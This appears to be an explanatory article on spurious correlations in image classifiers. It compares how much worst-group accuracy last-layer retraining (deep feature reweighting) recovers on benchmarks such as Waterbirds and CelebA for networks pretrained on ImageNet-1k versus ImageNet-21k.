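# ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k supervised pretraining: how much worst-group accuracy last-layer retraining recovers, and why

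## Spurious correlations, the two ImageNet label sets and last-layer retraining

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and some property of the data that has nothing to do with what the label means. Image classifiers learn such links easily. If nearly every training photograph of a waterbird shows water, a network can lower its training error by recognising water, but it will then misclassify a duck standing in a wood. Average accuracy on similar data hides these errors because ducks in woods are rare there too.

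Researchers can recover much of the accuracy on those rare cases with little extra training. They keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new final layer on a small set of images in which the correlation does not hold. How much accuracy they recover depends on the network, and in particular on the images and labels used in pretraining, the training it received before the task at hand. Most image classifiers start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using either a subset with 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1k) or the full collection with about 21,000 (ImageNet-21k). In the published comparisons, networks pretrained on the larger set tend to recover more. The reason is hard to establish because the two sets differ in several ways.

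### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the standard test case, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), using the outlines it supplies, and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatrosses to mallards, are labeled waterbirds, and every other species is labeled a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

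The bird is the core feature here, the property that defines the label. The background is the spurious attribute: it predicts the label in the training data, but not in every group. A group consists of the examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the full counts:

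| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The training column adds up to the 4,795 images that Sagawa and colleagues report. Because they made the images themselves, they could split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, which gives the rare combinations enough images for a usable estimate. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds in those two sets by more than three to one.

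Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid (x,y) \in g\big)$$

Suppose a classifier looks only at the background and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water. It is right on every landbird on land and every waterbird on water, which together make up 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. Its average accuracy is therefore 95%, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. (On Waterbirds, researchers compute the average by weighting each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, so the even backgrounds of the test set do not affect it.)

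Real networks fall between this caricature and a classifier that uses only the bird. The usual training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples, regardless of group. When Sagawa and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. It had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning anything from them that carried over reliably to new ones. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, so 100% accuracy is not a sensible target.

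### Three other benchmarks

The second benchmark in general use draws on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious attribute is gender, since about 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, 182 validation images and 180 test images. A single test photograph therefore changes their accuracy by more than half a point, so a one-point difference between two networks can amount to just two photographs.

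Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, added two datasets that look much less like ImageNet. In WILDS-FMOW, the classifier sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The building's appearance is the core feature, and the region of the world is the spurious attribute. The groups are defined by region alone. Europe has 34,816 training images and Africa has 1,582. The goal is a classifier that works in every region, not one that ignores the region. The validation and test images both date from later years than the training images, so a last layer refit on validation data adapts to the newer period as well as to the underrepresented regions.

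CXR-14 contains chest X-rays. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the core feature is the appearance of the lung itself. Many of the patients with the condition already have a chest drain, which is the treatment for it, and a network can find the drain instead of the disease. The hard group is sick patients without a drain, of whom the validation set has 204. There are no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so the four-way design of Waterbirds is impossible. Izmailov and colleagues refit the last layer on all the validation data without balancing, and in place of accuracy they report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. (Their training count for healthy patients, 71,629, is identical to their count of non-blond women in CelebA, and is probably a copying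 slip.)

The discussion below therefore relies mostly on Waterbirds and CelebA. In both datasets, the classifier should ignore the spurious attribute, and the evaluation fits that aim.

### ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English that represents each concept as a set of synonyms, or "synset", and links general concepts to more specific ones. For example, a swan is classed as an aquatic bird, and therefore also as a bird, a vertebrate and an animal. By August 2014 the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This collection is ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22k.

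The organisers of an annual recognition contest selected ImageNet-1k from the full ImageNet, and its class list has not changed since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. No class is an ancestor of another in WordNet, so the labels are mutually exclusive. Some of the 1,000 classes are very specific, including 120 dog breeds.

ImageNet-21k is labeled less consistently than ImageNet-1k. Each image has one label, but not necessarily the most specific one that fits. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". Class sizes range from fewer than ten images to thousands. To make the set easier to train on, Ridnik and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than 500 images and called the result ImageNet-21K-P. This removed about half of the classes but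 only 13% of the images.

| Label set | Images | Classes | Mean images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (training) | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 1,281 |
| ImageNet-21k | 14,197,122 | 21,841 | 650 |
| ImageNet-21K-P | 12,358,688 | 11,221 | 1,101 |

The full ImageNet-21k collection has 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and 22 times as many classes, but about half as many images per class. It also contains ImageNet-1k's training images. Because the two sets differ in both the number of images and the labels, comparing a network pretrained on one with a network pretrained on the other cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

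Papers quote other totals for these sets, mostly because they count different things. ImageNet-1k has 1,431,167 images including its 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images, and many authors round the training set down to 1.2 million. Ridnik and colleagues set aside 50 images per class of ImageNet-21K-P for validation, which leaves about 11.8 million for training. The full collection has also changed since 2014. The ImageNet team reports that it removed 2,702 synsets under "person" that could lead models to behave in problematic ways. Hugging Face, a hosting service for models and datasets, has a copy of the resulting Winter 2021 release with 19,167 classes. That is 2,674 fewer than before, which does not quite match the reported 2,702. The same cleaning that produced ImageNet-21K-P leaves 10,450 classes of the newer release, according to the page for Hugging Face's *imagenet w21 p*. The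 removal matters for CelebA in particular, because the older release had many more classes for kinds of people. Only three of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes are people categories.

Many published checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) were trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k, and Izmailov and colleagues include such checkpoints in their comparisons. Ridnik and colleagues recommend the reverse order to save time, starting from ImageNet-1k weights and training for 80 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet-21K-P. They get similar accuracy from a random start with 140 epochs. The phrase "pretrained on ImageNet-21k" therefore doesn't specify which label set was used last.

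### Deep feature reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the standard form of last-layer retraining, deep feature reweighting (DFR).

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the final layer, or head. What remains is the backbone, which turns an image $x$ into a vector of features $z = e(x)$. For a ResNet-50 the vector has 2,048 entries.
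3. Run the backbone over held-out images whose groups are known, normally the benchmark's validation set. Save the feature vectors and rescale each feature to zero mean and unit standard deviation.
4. Keep every image of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to the balanced features, with an L1 penalty on its weights.
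6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with fresh draws, average the ten sets of weights, and use the result as the new head.

With labels $y_i$ coded as $+1$ and $-1$, step 5 looks for the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\big)$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and a smaller $C$ gives it more influence. $C$ is the only setting that the method has to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1, fitting on half of the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on the whole validation set with the best value. (LaBonte and colleagues describe the original method as fitting on half of the set only, which does not match the inventors' account of the final fit.)

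The smallest Waterbirds validation groups have 133 images each, so the balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532 images, while the new head has 2,048 weights. Barring coincidences among the feature vectors, a linear classifier with that many weights can fit any labels for those images perfectly, even random ones, in infinitely many ways. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the weights rely on birds rather than on leftover background features or noise. The L1 penalty narrows the choice by favouring solutions in which most weights are exactly zero, which drops features that contribute little. Without it, recovered accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The form of the penalty seems to matter less. LaBonte and colleagues used a fixed L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, in their own implementation and reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA.

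Averaging fits from several draws addresses a different weakness of small samples, which is that each draw leaves out much of the data. Every Waterbirds draw contains the same 266 waterbirds but only 266 of the 933 landbirds, and ten draws together use nearly all the landbirds. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with an average of three fits.

### What the first experiments found

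Base WGA is a network's worst-group accuracy as originally trained, and recovered WGA is its worst-group accuracy after the last layer is retrained. For a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet-1k weights, Kirichenko and colleagues measured a base WGA of 74.9% and a recovered WGA of 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, WGA rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had proposed for the same problem, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group and needs a group label for every training image. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy by about four points on each benchmark (98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA).

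A linear refit cannot add information that the features lack, so the backbone must already have represented the birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly, without refitting the last layer. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of spurious correlation, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

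| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on Waterbirds without any images of birds on the "wrong" background, and it misclassified most of its worst group on ordinary test images. When the background was removed, it did about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

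The authors also found that the score a network gives an image before the final decision is close to the sum of two scores, one for the bird alone and one for the background alone. When a waterbird is pictured in a forest, its shape raises the score for "waterbird" and the trees lower it. If the last layer gives the trees enough weight, the network misclassifies the image. Refitting the last layer on data in which the background no longer predicts the label removes most of that weight.

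The grey-background test shows that the bird features are present after training on Waterbirds, but it can't show whether they came from that training or from ImageNet pretraining, because all of these networks started from ImageNet weights. Further runs by Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that, for Waterbirds, the features came from pretraining. When they applied DFR to a frozen backbone that had never been trained on Waterbirds, they recovered 88.7% worst-group accuracy, only about four points less than with the fine-tuned backbone. When they trained on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR recovered 53.9%, which they attribute to the 4,795 training images being too few to learn good features from scratch.

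The result was reversed on CelebA. Its 162,770 portraits were enough to train a model from random weights to 85.0%, while the frozen ImageNet backbone reached only 73.1%. ImageNet-1k has many bird classes and hardly any for people, so one would expect this contrast if the pretraining classes mattered, but the difference in size between the two training sets would also explain a good part of it.

### Why recovered accuracy serves as the measure of features

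A classifier's base worst-group accuracy depends on both its backbone and its head. A low value may mean that the backbone's features do not separate waterbirds from landbirds, or that they do but the head relies on the background anyway. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) replaces each network's head with one fitted in the same way to the same kind of balanced data, so any remaining difference between two networks should come mainly from their features.

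Kirichenko and colleagues provide a check on this reading. They trained the same ResNet-50 on Waterbirds under eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Base WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but WGA after last-layer retraining ranged only from 88.0% to 93.1%. The network with the lowest base WGA reached 88.0% after retraining. Base WGA on Waterbirds also varied widely in earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues. Their ERM-trained ResNet-50 scored 60.0% after full training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on the weights, and 6.7% when they stopped after one epoch.

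Last-layer retraining can also show whether a training method improves the features or only their weighting. Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO on Waterbirds and found a base WGA of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After DFR, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Group DRO had learned to weight the features better, but its features were no better than ERM's.

Recovered WGA measures how well a linear classifier can extract the core feature when trained on a few hundred labelled images under a particular penalty. A backbone that represents the bird in a form no linear classifier can use would score badly. One that spreads the information thinly over many features might also score badly, because the classifier has only 532 images to learn from. Recovered WGA also depends somewhat on how the network was fine-tuned. Those eight Waterbirds runs used one architecture and the same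 pretrained weights, but their recovered accuracies still differ by five points. A gap of that size between an ImageNet-1k network and an ImageNet-21k network could therefore come from the fine-tuning settings alone, unless the comparison held them fixed or tuned them equally well for both.

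## The effect of larger pretraining before the last layer is retrained

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k with networks of the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They trained every network on Waterbirds with ordinary ERM and did not refit the last layer on balanced data, so all their figures are base worst-group accuracy (WGA). The ImageNet-21k network had higher WGA in every Waterbirds pair, often by a wide margin. Some of that margin may come from other differences within each pair rather than from the larger label set.

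### Results on Waterbirds

Ghosal and colleagues used two families of networks, Big Transfer (BiT) and vision transformers. BiT networks are convolutional ResNets. R50x1 has 50 layers of normal width, R101x1 has 101, and R50x3 has 50 layers that are three times as wide. BiT-S was pretrained on ImageNet-1k and BiT-M on ImageNet-21k. Vision transformers cut an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and use attention to combine information across all the patches. The version pretrained on ImageNet-21k is called ViT, and the one pretrained on ImageNet-1k is called DeiT.

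They downloaded published checkpoints and fine-tuned all the weights in batches of 512 images. The BiT networks got 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. The transformers got a learning rate of 0.03 and 1,000 steps, or 2,000 for the Base size. On 4,795 training images, that is about 53 passes through the data for BiT and 107 or 214 for the transformers. (The sample commands on the authors' code page, *vit spurious robustness* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022), set 700 steps for the transformers, although the notes below them give 1,000 and 2,000.)

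They also measured what they call consistency. They made 11,788 pairs of images, each pair showing one bird on a water background and on a land background. Consistency is the share of correct predictions that stay the same when the background changes:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(\bar{x}_i) = f(x_i)\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $\bar{x}_i$ are the two images of a pair. A classifier that looks only at the background scores 0%, because its answer flips with every swap. A classifier that always answers "landbird" scores 100%, so consistency means little without an accuracy figure. There are as many pairs as photographs in the full CUB collection, so many of these birds were probably in the training set.

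| Network | Parameters | Base WGA, 1k | Base WGA, 21k | Gain | Consistency, 1k | Consistency, 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 23.5M | 63.5% | 75.1% | 11.6 | 78.7% | 88.9% |
| BiT R101x1 | 42.5M | 64.9% | 77.5% | 12.6 | 80.8% | 92.2% |
| BiT R50x3 | 211M | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| DeiT/ViT Tiny | 5.6M | 41.8% | 71.7% | 29.9 | 71.1% | 77.6% |
| DeiT/ViT Small | 21.8M | 46.7% | 85.5% | 38.8 | 74.3% | 93.3% |
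| DeiT/ViT Base | 86.1M | 44.6% | 89.3% | 44.7 | 71.9% | 93.9% |

Ghosal and colleagues ran each setting three times. The standard deviation of WGA was between 0.2 and 2.0 points for the ImageNet-21k networks. They report no spread for the ImageNet-1k networks, but even the smallest gain in the table is too large to be explained by variation of that size.

The DeiT networks had worst-group accuracy (WGA) below 50%, as one would expect if they relied heavily on the background. Larger networks did consistently better only after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. R50x3 had the lowest WGA of the three BiT networks after ImageNet-1k pretraining and the highest after ImageNet-21k.

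### How well matched the pairs are

The BiT pairs are fairly well controlled. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, trained both versions with the same optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image cropping. Both ran for 90 epochs, but an epoch of ImageNet-21k is 11 times as long. BiT-S therefore processed about 115 million images, counting repeats, in roughly 28,000 gradient steps, while BiT-M processed about 1.28 billion in roughly 312,000 steps.

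The extra computation matters. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k with the amount of computation usually used for ImageNet-1k, only about eight passes through the larger set, the network did worse on ImageNet-1k than one trained on it directly. The larger set helped only when they trained three or ten times longer. They did not test Waterbirds, so it is unclear how much of the gain of 12 to 20 points would remain at equal computation. Longer training can reasonably be considered part of using a larger dataset, but then the BiT gain reflects the combined effect of more images, different labels and more training steps.

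The transformer pairs are much less comparable. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, designed DeiT to work with ImageNet-1k alone. They kept ViT's architecture but changed the training recipe, which ran for 300 epochs and included label smoothing, which shifts a tenth of the target probability from the true class to the others, and repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of an image in the same batch.

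*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) used different training recipes for the two datasets. It trained the original ViT-Base on ImageNet-21k for 90 epochs with a weight decay of 0.03, while its ImageNet-1k runs used 300 epochs, ten times the weight decay and three times the learning rate. The paper also found that transformers need strong regularization on a small training set and still perform worse than BiT there, which agrees with the low DeiT figures in the table.

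It is also unclear which ViT recipe Ghosal and colleagues tested, because they took their checkpoints from timm, Ross Wightman's library of image models, without saying which ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe only Base, Large and Huge networks, so the Small and Tiny checkpoints must come from later work, probably *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), which Wightman co-authored.

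Steiner and colleagues also found that more computation, combined with suitable augmentation and regularization, could improve accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in training images. Their ImageNet-21k transformers matched or beat transformers trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images. Since ImageNet-21k has 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, the difference between the DeiT and ViT recipes could plausibly matter as much as the difference in data.

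### Better-matched transformers

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, the journal version of the 2022 paper, Ghosal and Li (2023) replaced the DeiT/ViT pairs with DeiT-III. In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) had revised the supervised training of vision transformers and tested their procedure on ImageNet-1k with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. Ghosal and Li also added Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. They kept the BiT results unchanged.

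| Network | Base WGA, 1k | Base WGA, 21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Small | 65.1% | 76.2% | 11.1 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 69.8% | 80.8% | 11.0 |
| DeiT-III Base | 69.6% | 82.5% | 12.9 |
| Swin Tiny | 50.7% | 78.5% | 27.8 |
| Swin Small | 62.5% | 83.2% | 20.7 |
| Swin Base | 61.7% | 87.5% | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 63.2% | 69.6% | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt Small | 67.6% | 74.2% | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 66.1% | 76.7% | 10.6 |

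For the Base transformer, the gain from ImageNet-21k falls from 44.7 points in the DeiT/ViT comparison to 12.9 with DeiT-III, mostly because the ImageNet-1k network has a higher base WGA. DeiT-Base and DeiT-III-Base have almost the same number of parameters and were both trained only on ImageNet-1k, but base WGA is 44.6% for DeiT-Base and 69.6% for DeiT-III-Base. This 25-point difference is about twice what DeiT-III-Base gains from ImageNet-21k. Unless the two papers fine-tuned these networks very differently, most of the original DeiT/ViT gap came from the training recipe.

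The DeiT-III pairs are also flawed. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet-21k networks on ImageNet-1k, and Ghosal and Li do not say whether the checkpoints they used had been fine-tuned this way. They do not compare the pretraining recipes for Swin and ConvNeXt, so the gains for those models, which range from 6 to 28 points, are hard to interpret. Still, the ImageNet-21k network does better in all fifteen Waterbirds pairs in the two versions. The gain is 11 to 20 points in the better-matched pairs, BiT and DeiT-III.

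Ghosal and colleagues also concluded that transformers resist spurious correlations better than convolutional networks when the pretraining set is large. Izmailov and colleagues later challenged this conclusion with ConvNeXt results. The difference in fine-tuning length is another reason to be cautious about it. In a ViT-Small run, average test accuracy levelled off after about 30 epochs, but accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until about 50, and the BiT networks were fine-tuned for only 53 epochs in total.

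The augmentation during fine-tuning changes base WGA more than pretraining does, but it does not remove the ImageNet-21k advantage. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned the R50x1 pair under seven augmentation settings. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, lowered BiT-M from 75.1% to 40.8% and BiT-S from 63.6% to 20.7%. AutoAugment, a learned set of image distortions, raised BiT-M to 78.8% and BiT-S to 65.4%. BiT-M stayed ahead in all seven settings, by 11.5 to 20.5 points.

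### Grey hair in CelebA

The CelebA results are weaker. Ghosal and colleagues used grey hair as the label instead of the usual blond hair, with gender still the spurious attribute. Their training data has 4,010 images of people with grey hair, 3,208 of them men. They report that about 80% of the men have grey hair and about 80% of the women have other hair colours. These figures imply a training set of roughly 8,000 portraits, about a twentieth of the usual number. The correlation is also weaker than in the blond-hair task. Base WGA on grey hair is already between 83% and 91% after ImageNet-1k pretraining, which leaves little room for improvement.

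Larger pretraining raised worst-group accuracy for the larger transformers. Base went from 88.0% with DeiT to 94.0% with ViT, and Small from 87.1% to 91.5%. With DeiT-III, the gains were 6.5 points for Base, 4.2 for Medium and 2.9 for Small. The effect on Tiny is unclear because Ghosal and colleagues report two figures for the same ViT network. In their appendix, they report 84.6%, slightly below DeiT's 85.7%, but in the main text they report 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs.

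For the BiT networks, the preprint and the journal article disagree:

| Network | 1k, preprint | 1k, journal | 21k, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 90.9% | 83.1% | 87.7% |
| BiT R101x1 | 90.2% | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| BiT R50x3 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 89.8% |

ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered WGA for two of the three networks in the preprint but raised it for all three in the journal version. Between versions, Ghosal and Li changed two worst-group values by five and eight points but left the same networks' average accuracies unchanged. They gave no reason in the appendix that reports these values. The new values may well be corrections, but until someone repeats the runs, the only BiT result on this task that both versions support is a 1.5-point gain for R50x3, about as large as the run-to-run variation for some of these networks.

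### Learning from a few counterexamples

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization from the few training images in which the correlation does not hold. This fits the training results, in which BiT-S and BiT-M both classify every Waterbirds image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The two models therefore differ only in how well they generalize from those images. ViT-Tiny is the exception, with 81.6% accuracy on its worst training group.

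To test the explanation, they removed a growing share of the waterbirds on land, up to 90%, which left five images, before fine-tuning ViT-Small and BiT-M R50x1. Worst-group accuracy fell for both networks as the group shrank. ViT-Small scored higher throughout, and BiT-M R50x1 ended near chance.

The experiment shows that both networks need the counterexamples and that ViT-Small makes better use of them. It provides little evidence about the effect of pretraining data because both networks had trained on ImageNet-21k. Ghosal and Li later cut the whole Waterbirds training set to a quarter and then a tenth of its size, keeping the group proportions the same. DeiT-III-Base fell from 82.5% to 71.7% and then 60.6%, and BiT-M R50x3 fell from 80.5% to 62.1% and then 52.2%. Every network in this experiment had also trained on ImageNet-21k. A direct test would remove the same images for both members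 of a BiT pair and check whether the gap between them widens.

### Better features or better weights

Even a perfectly matched pair would leave open why base WGA rose. Because a network's score is roughly a bird score plus a background score, the score in favour of the right class, when the background points to the wrong one, is approximately

$$m = w_c z_c - w_s z_s$$

where $z_c$ is how strongly the backbone's features indicate the bird, $z_s$ is how strongly they indicate the background, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weights that the last layer gives them. The network is right when $m$ is positive. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k might increase $z_c$, which would mean better features. It might also leave the features as they are and lead ERM to a solution with a smaller $w_s$. Base WGA rises in both cases.

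Consistency does not distinguish the two either, because it depends on the same condition. If the network classifies a bird correctly on its usual background, it will give the bird the same label on the other background exactly when $w_c z_c$ exceeds $w_s z_s$.

Ghosal and Li tried to isolate the effect of the pretrained features by freezing the ImageNet-21k backbones and training only a linear classifier on top. Worst-group accuracy was 68.3% for ViT-Base, 35.9% for ViT-Small and 62.1% for BiT-M R50x1, all well below the fine-tuned networks. They concluded that strong pretrained features alone do not explain the improvement.

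But they fitted the linear classifier to the skewed Waterbirds training set, where putting weight on the background helps predict the label. The classifier on ViT-Small got only 39.3% of its worst group right, even on the training images. With balanced data, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% worst-group accuracy from a frozen ImageNet-1k backbone. A low score from a classifier trained on skewed data is therefore weak evidence that the features are poor.

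Large gaps in base WGA can also disappear once both networks have a new last layer. The gap between group DRO and ERM disappeared after DFR, even though it was larger than any BiT network's gain from ImageNet-21k. The pretraining gains might also disappear, or they might persist. Neither version of the study tested this by refitting the last layer of both networks in a pair on the same balanced images.

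## What last-layer retraining recovers from each kind of pretraining

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closest to running that test in *Change is Hard*. They retrained the last layers of networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, comparing networks with the same architecture. On Waterbirds, ImageNet-21k pretraining raised the recovered worst-group accuracy of a vision transformer by about seven points but didn't change that of a ResNet-50.

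Izmailov and colleagues report more striking results, including a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% after last-layer retraining for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Their study covers far more networks, but its main results compare a ResNet-50 with a newer and much larger architecture.

### One procedure for 78 networks

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on WILDS-FMOW and 40 on CXR-14. The networks range from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-XLarge and ViT-Huge. The ConvNeXt and ViT networks come in versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k and on ImageNet-21k. A few other networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k images without labels.

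Every network was trained the same way on a given dataset. Training on Waterbirds ran for 100 epochs in batches of 32, with a starting learning rate of 0.003 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training on the other datasets ran for 20 epochs in batches of 100. Each network then underwent DFR, in its unbalanced form on CXR-14.

Izmailov and colleagues used the same settings for every model. They took these settings from Kirichenko and colleagues, who had worked mainly with ResNet-50, and did not tune them for other designs. They warn that the settings suit some of the vision transformers badly and expect that tuning would improve the results, especially for transformers. A low recovered WGA for a fine-tuned transformer in this study may therefore reflect poor fine-tuning rather than poor pretraining.

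The length of fine-tuning matters less for recovered WGA than for base WGA. Izmailov and colleagues tracked their default networks through training and found that recovered WGA came close to its best value within five epochs on every dataset. Further training changed it little, even where base WGA got worse.

They also retrained the last layer to tell land from water instead of classifying birds, to test how well the features represent the spurious attribute. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds without data augmentation, worst-group accuracy on this task was 91.4%, about the same as on the bird task. A backbone can evidently represent the bird well without losing information about the background. On CelebA, fine-tuning made gender harder to predict from the features of many networks, but on Waterbirds and FMOW it had no consistent effect on how well the features predicted the spurious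 attribute.

### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

A frozen backbone shows the effect of pretraining more clearly, because the result doesn't depend on fine-tuning settings. The table below compares the recovered WGA of frozen and fine-tuned backbones. The figures come from Izmailov and colleagues, except the one for the frozen ResNet-50 on CelebA, which comes from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Backbone | ResNet-50, 1k | ConvNeXt, 21k | Gap |
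|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Frozen | 88.2% | 94.0% (Large) | 5.8 |
| Waterbirds | Fine-tuned | 91.1% | 94.3% (Large) | 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | Fine-tuned | 91.1% | 97.2% (Large, 21k then 1k) | 6.1 |
| CelebA | Frozen | 73.1% | 88.3% (XLarge) | 15.2 |
| CelebA | Fine-tuned | 89.4% | 92.2% (Large, 21k then 1k) | 2.8 |
| FMOW | Fine-tuned | 41.6% | 50.6% (Small) | 9.0 |

The rows differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the gaps could come from the network, the training recipe, the data or a mix of these. The 97.2% and 92.2% are also the best results from dozens of networks, so they probably include some luck.

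The fine-tuned ResNet-50 figures are means of three runs, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 0.9 points. For Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues also quote 92.9%, the same figure Kirichenko and colleagues had reported for that architecture. If 92.9% is the better estimate, the gap in the second row shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.4.

Fine-tuning narrows the gap on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, it adds 2.9 points to the ResNet-50 (or 4.7, using the higher figure) and only 0.3 to ConvNeXt-Large. On CelebA, it adds about 16 points to the ResNet-50, while the best fine-tuned ConvNeXt is only four points above the frozen one. CelebA seems large enough for a network to learn most of what its pretraining left out. If so, the choice of pretraining data should matter most when a project has few images of its own or lacks the resources to fine-tune.

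Izmailov and colleagues found that the frozen ConvNeXt-Large, which had never been trained on Waterbirds, beat every result they knew of from networks that had. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, particularly for networks with large-scale pretraining, and they point out that many of its bird species are ImageNet-21k classes.

Before last-layer retraining, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Large with both pretraining stages had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for the ResNet-50. Retraining the last layer of each model cut this gap from 20 points to 6, so most of the ConvNeXt's apparent advantage came from how its last layer weighted the features.

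### Average accuracy and recovered accuracy

Izmailov and colleagues plotted each network's average accuracy after fine-tuning against the worst-group accuracy that last-layer retraining recovered. On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, the points fall close to a straight line. Networks with higher average accuracy also have features from which a linear classifier recovers higher worst-group accuracy.

Base WGA follows average accuracy less closely. On Waterbirds, many networks had a base WGA of around 20%, and among these networks average accuracy was a poor predictor of base WGA. On CelebA, the highest base WGA was 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Its average accuracy was 95.45%, below ConvNeXt-XLarge's 96.2%.

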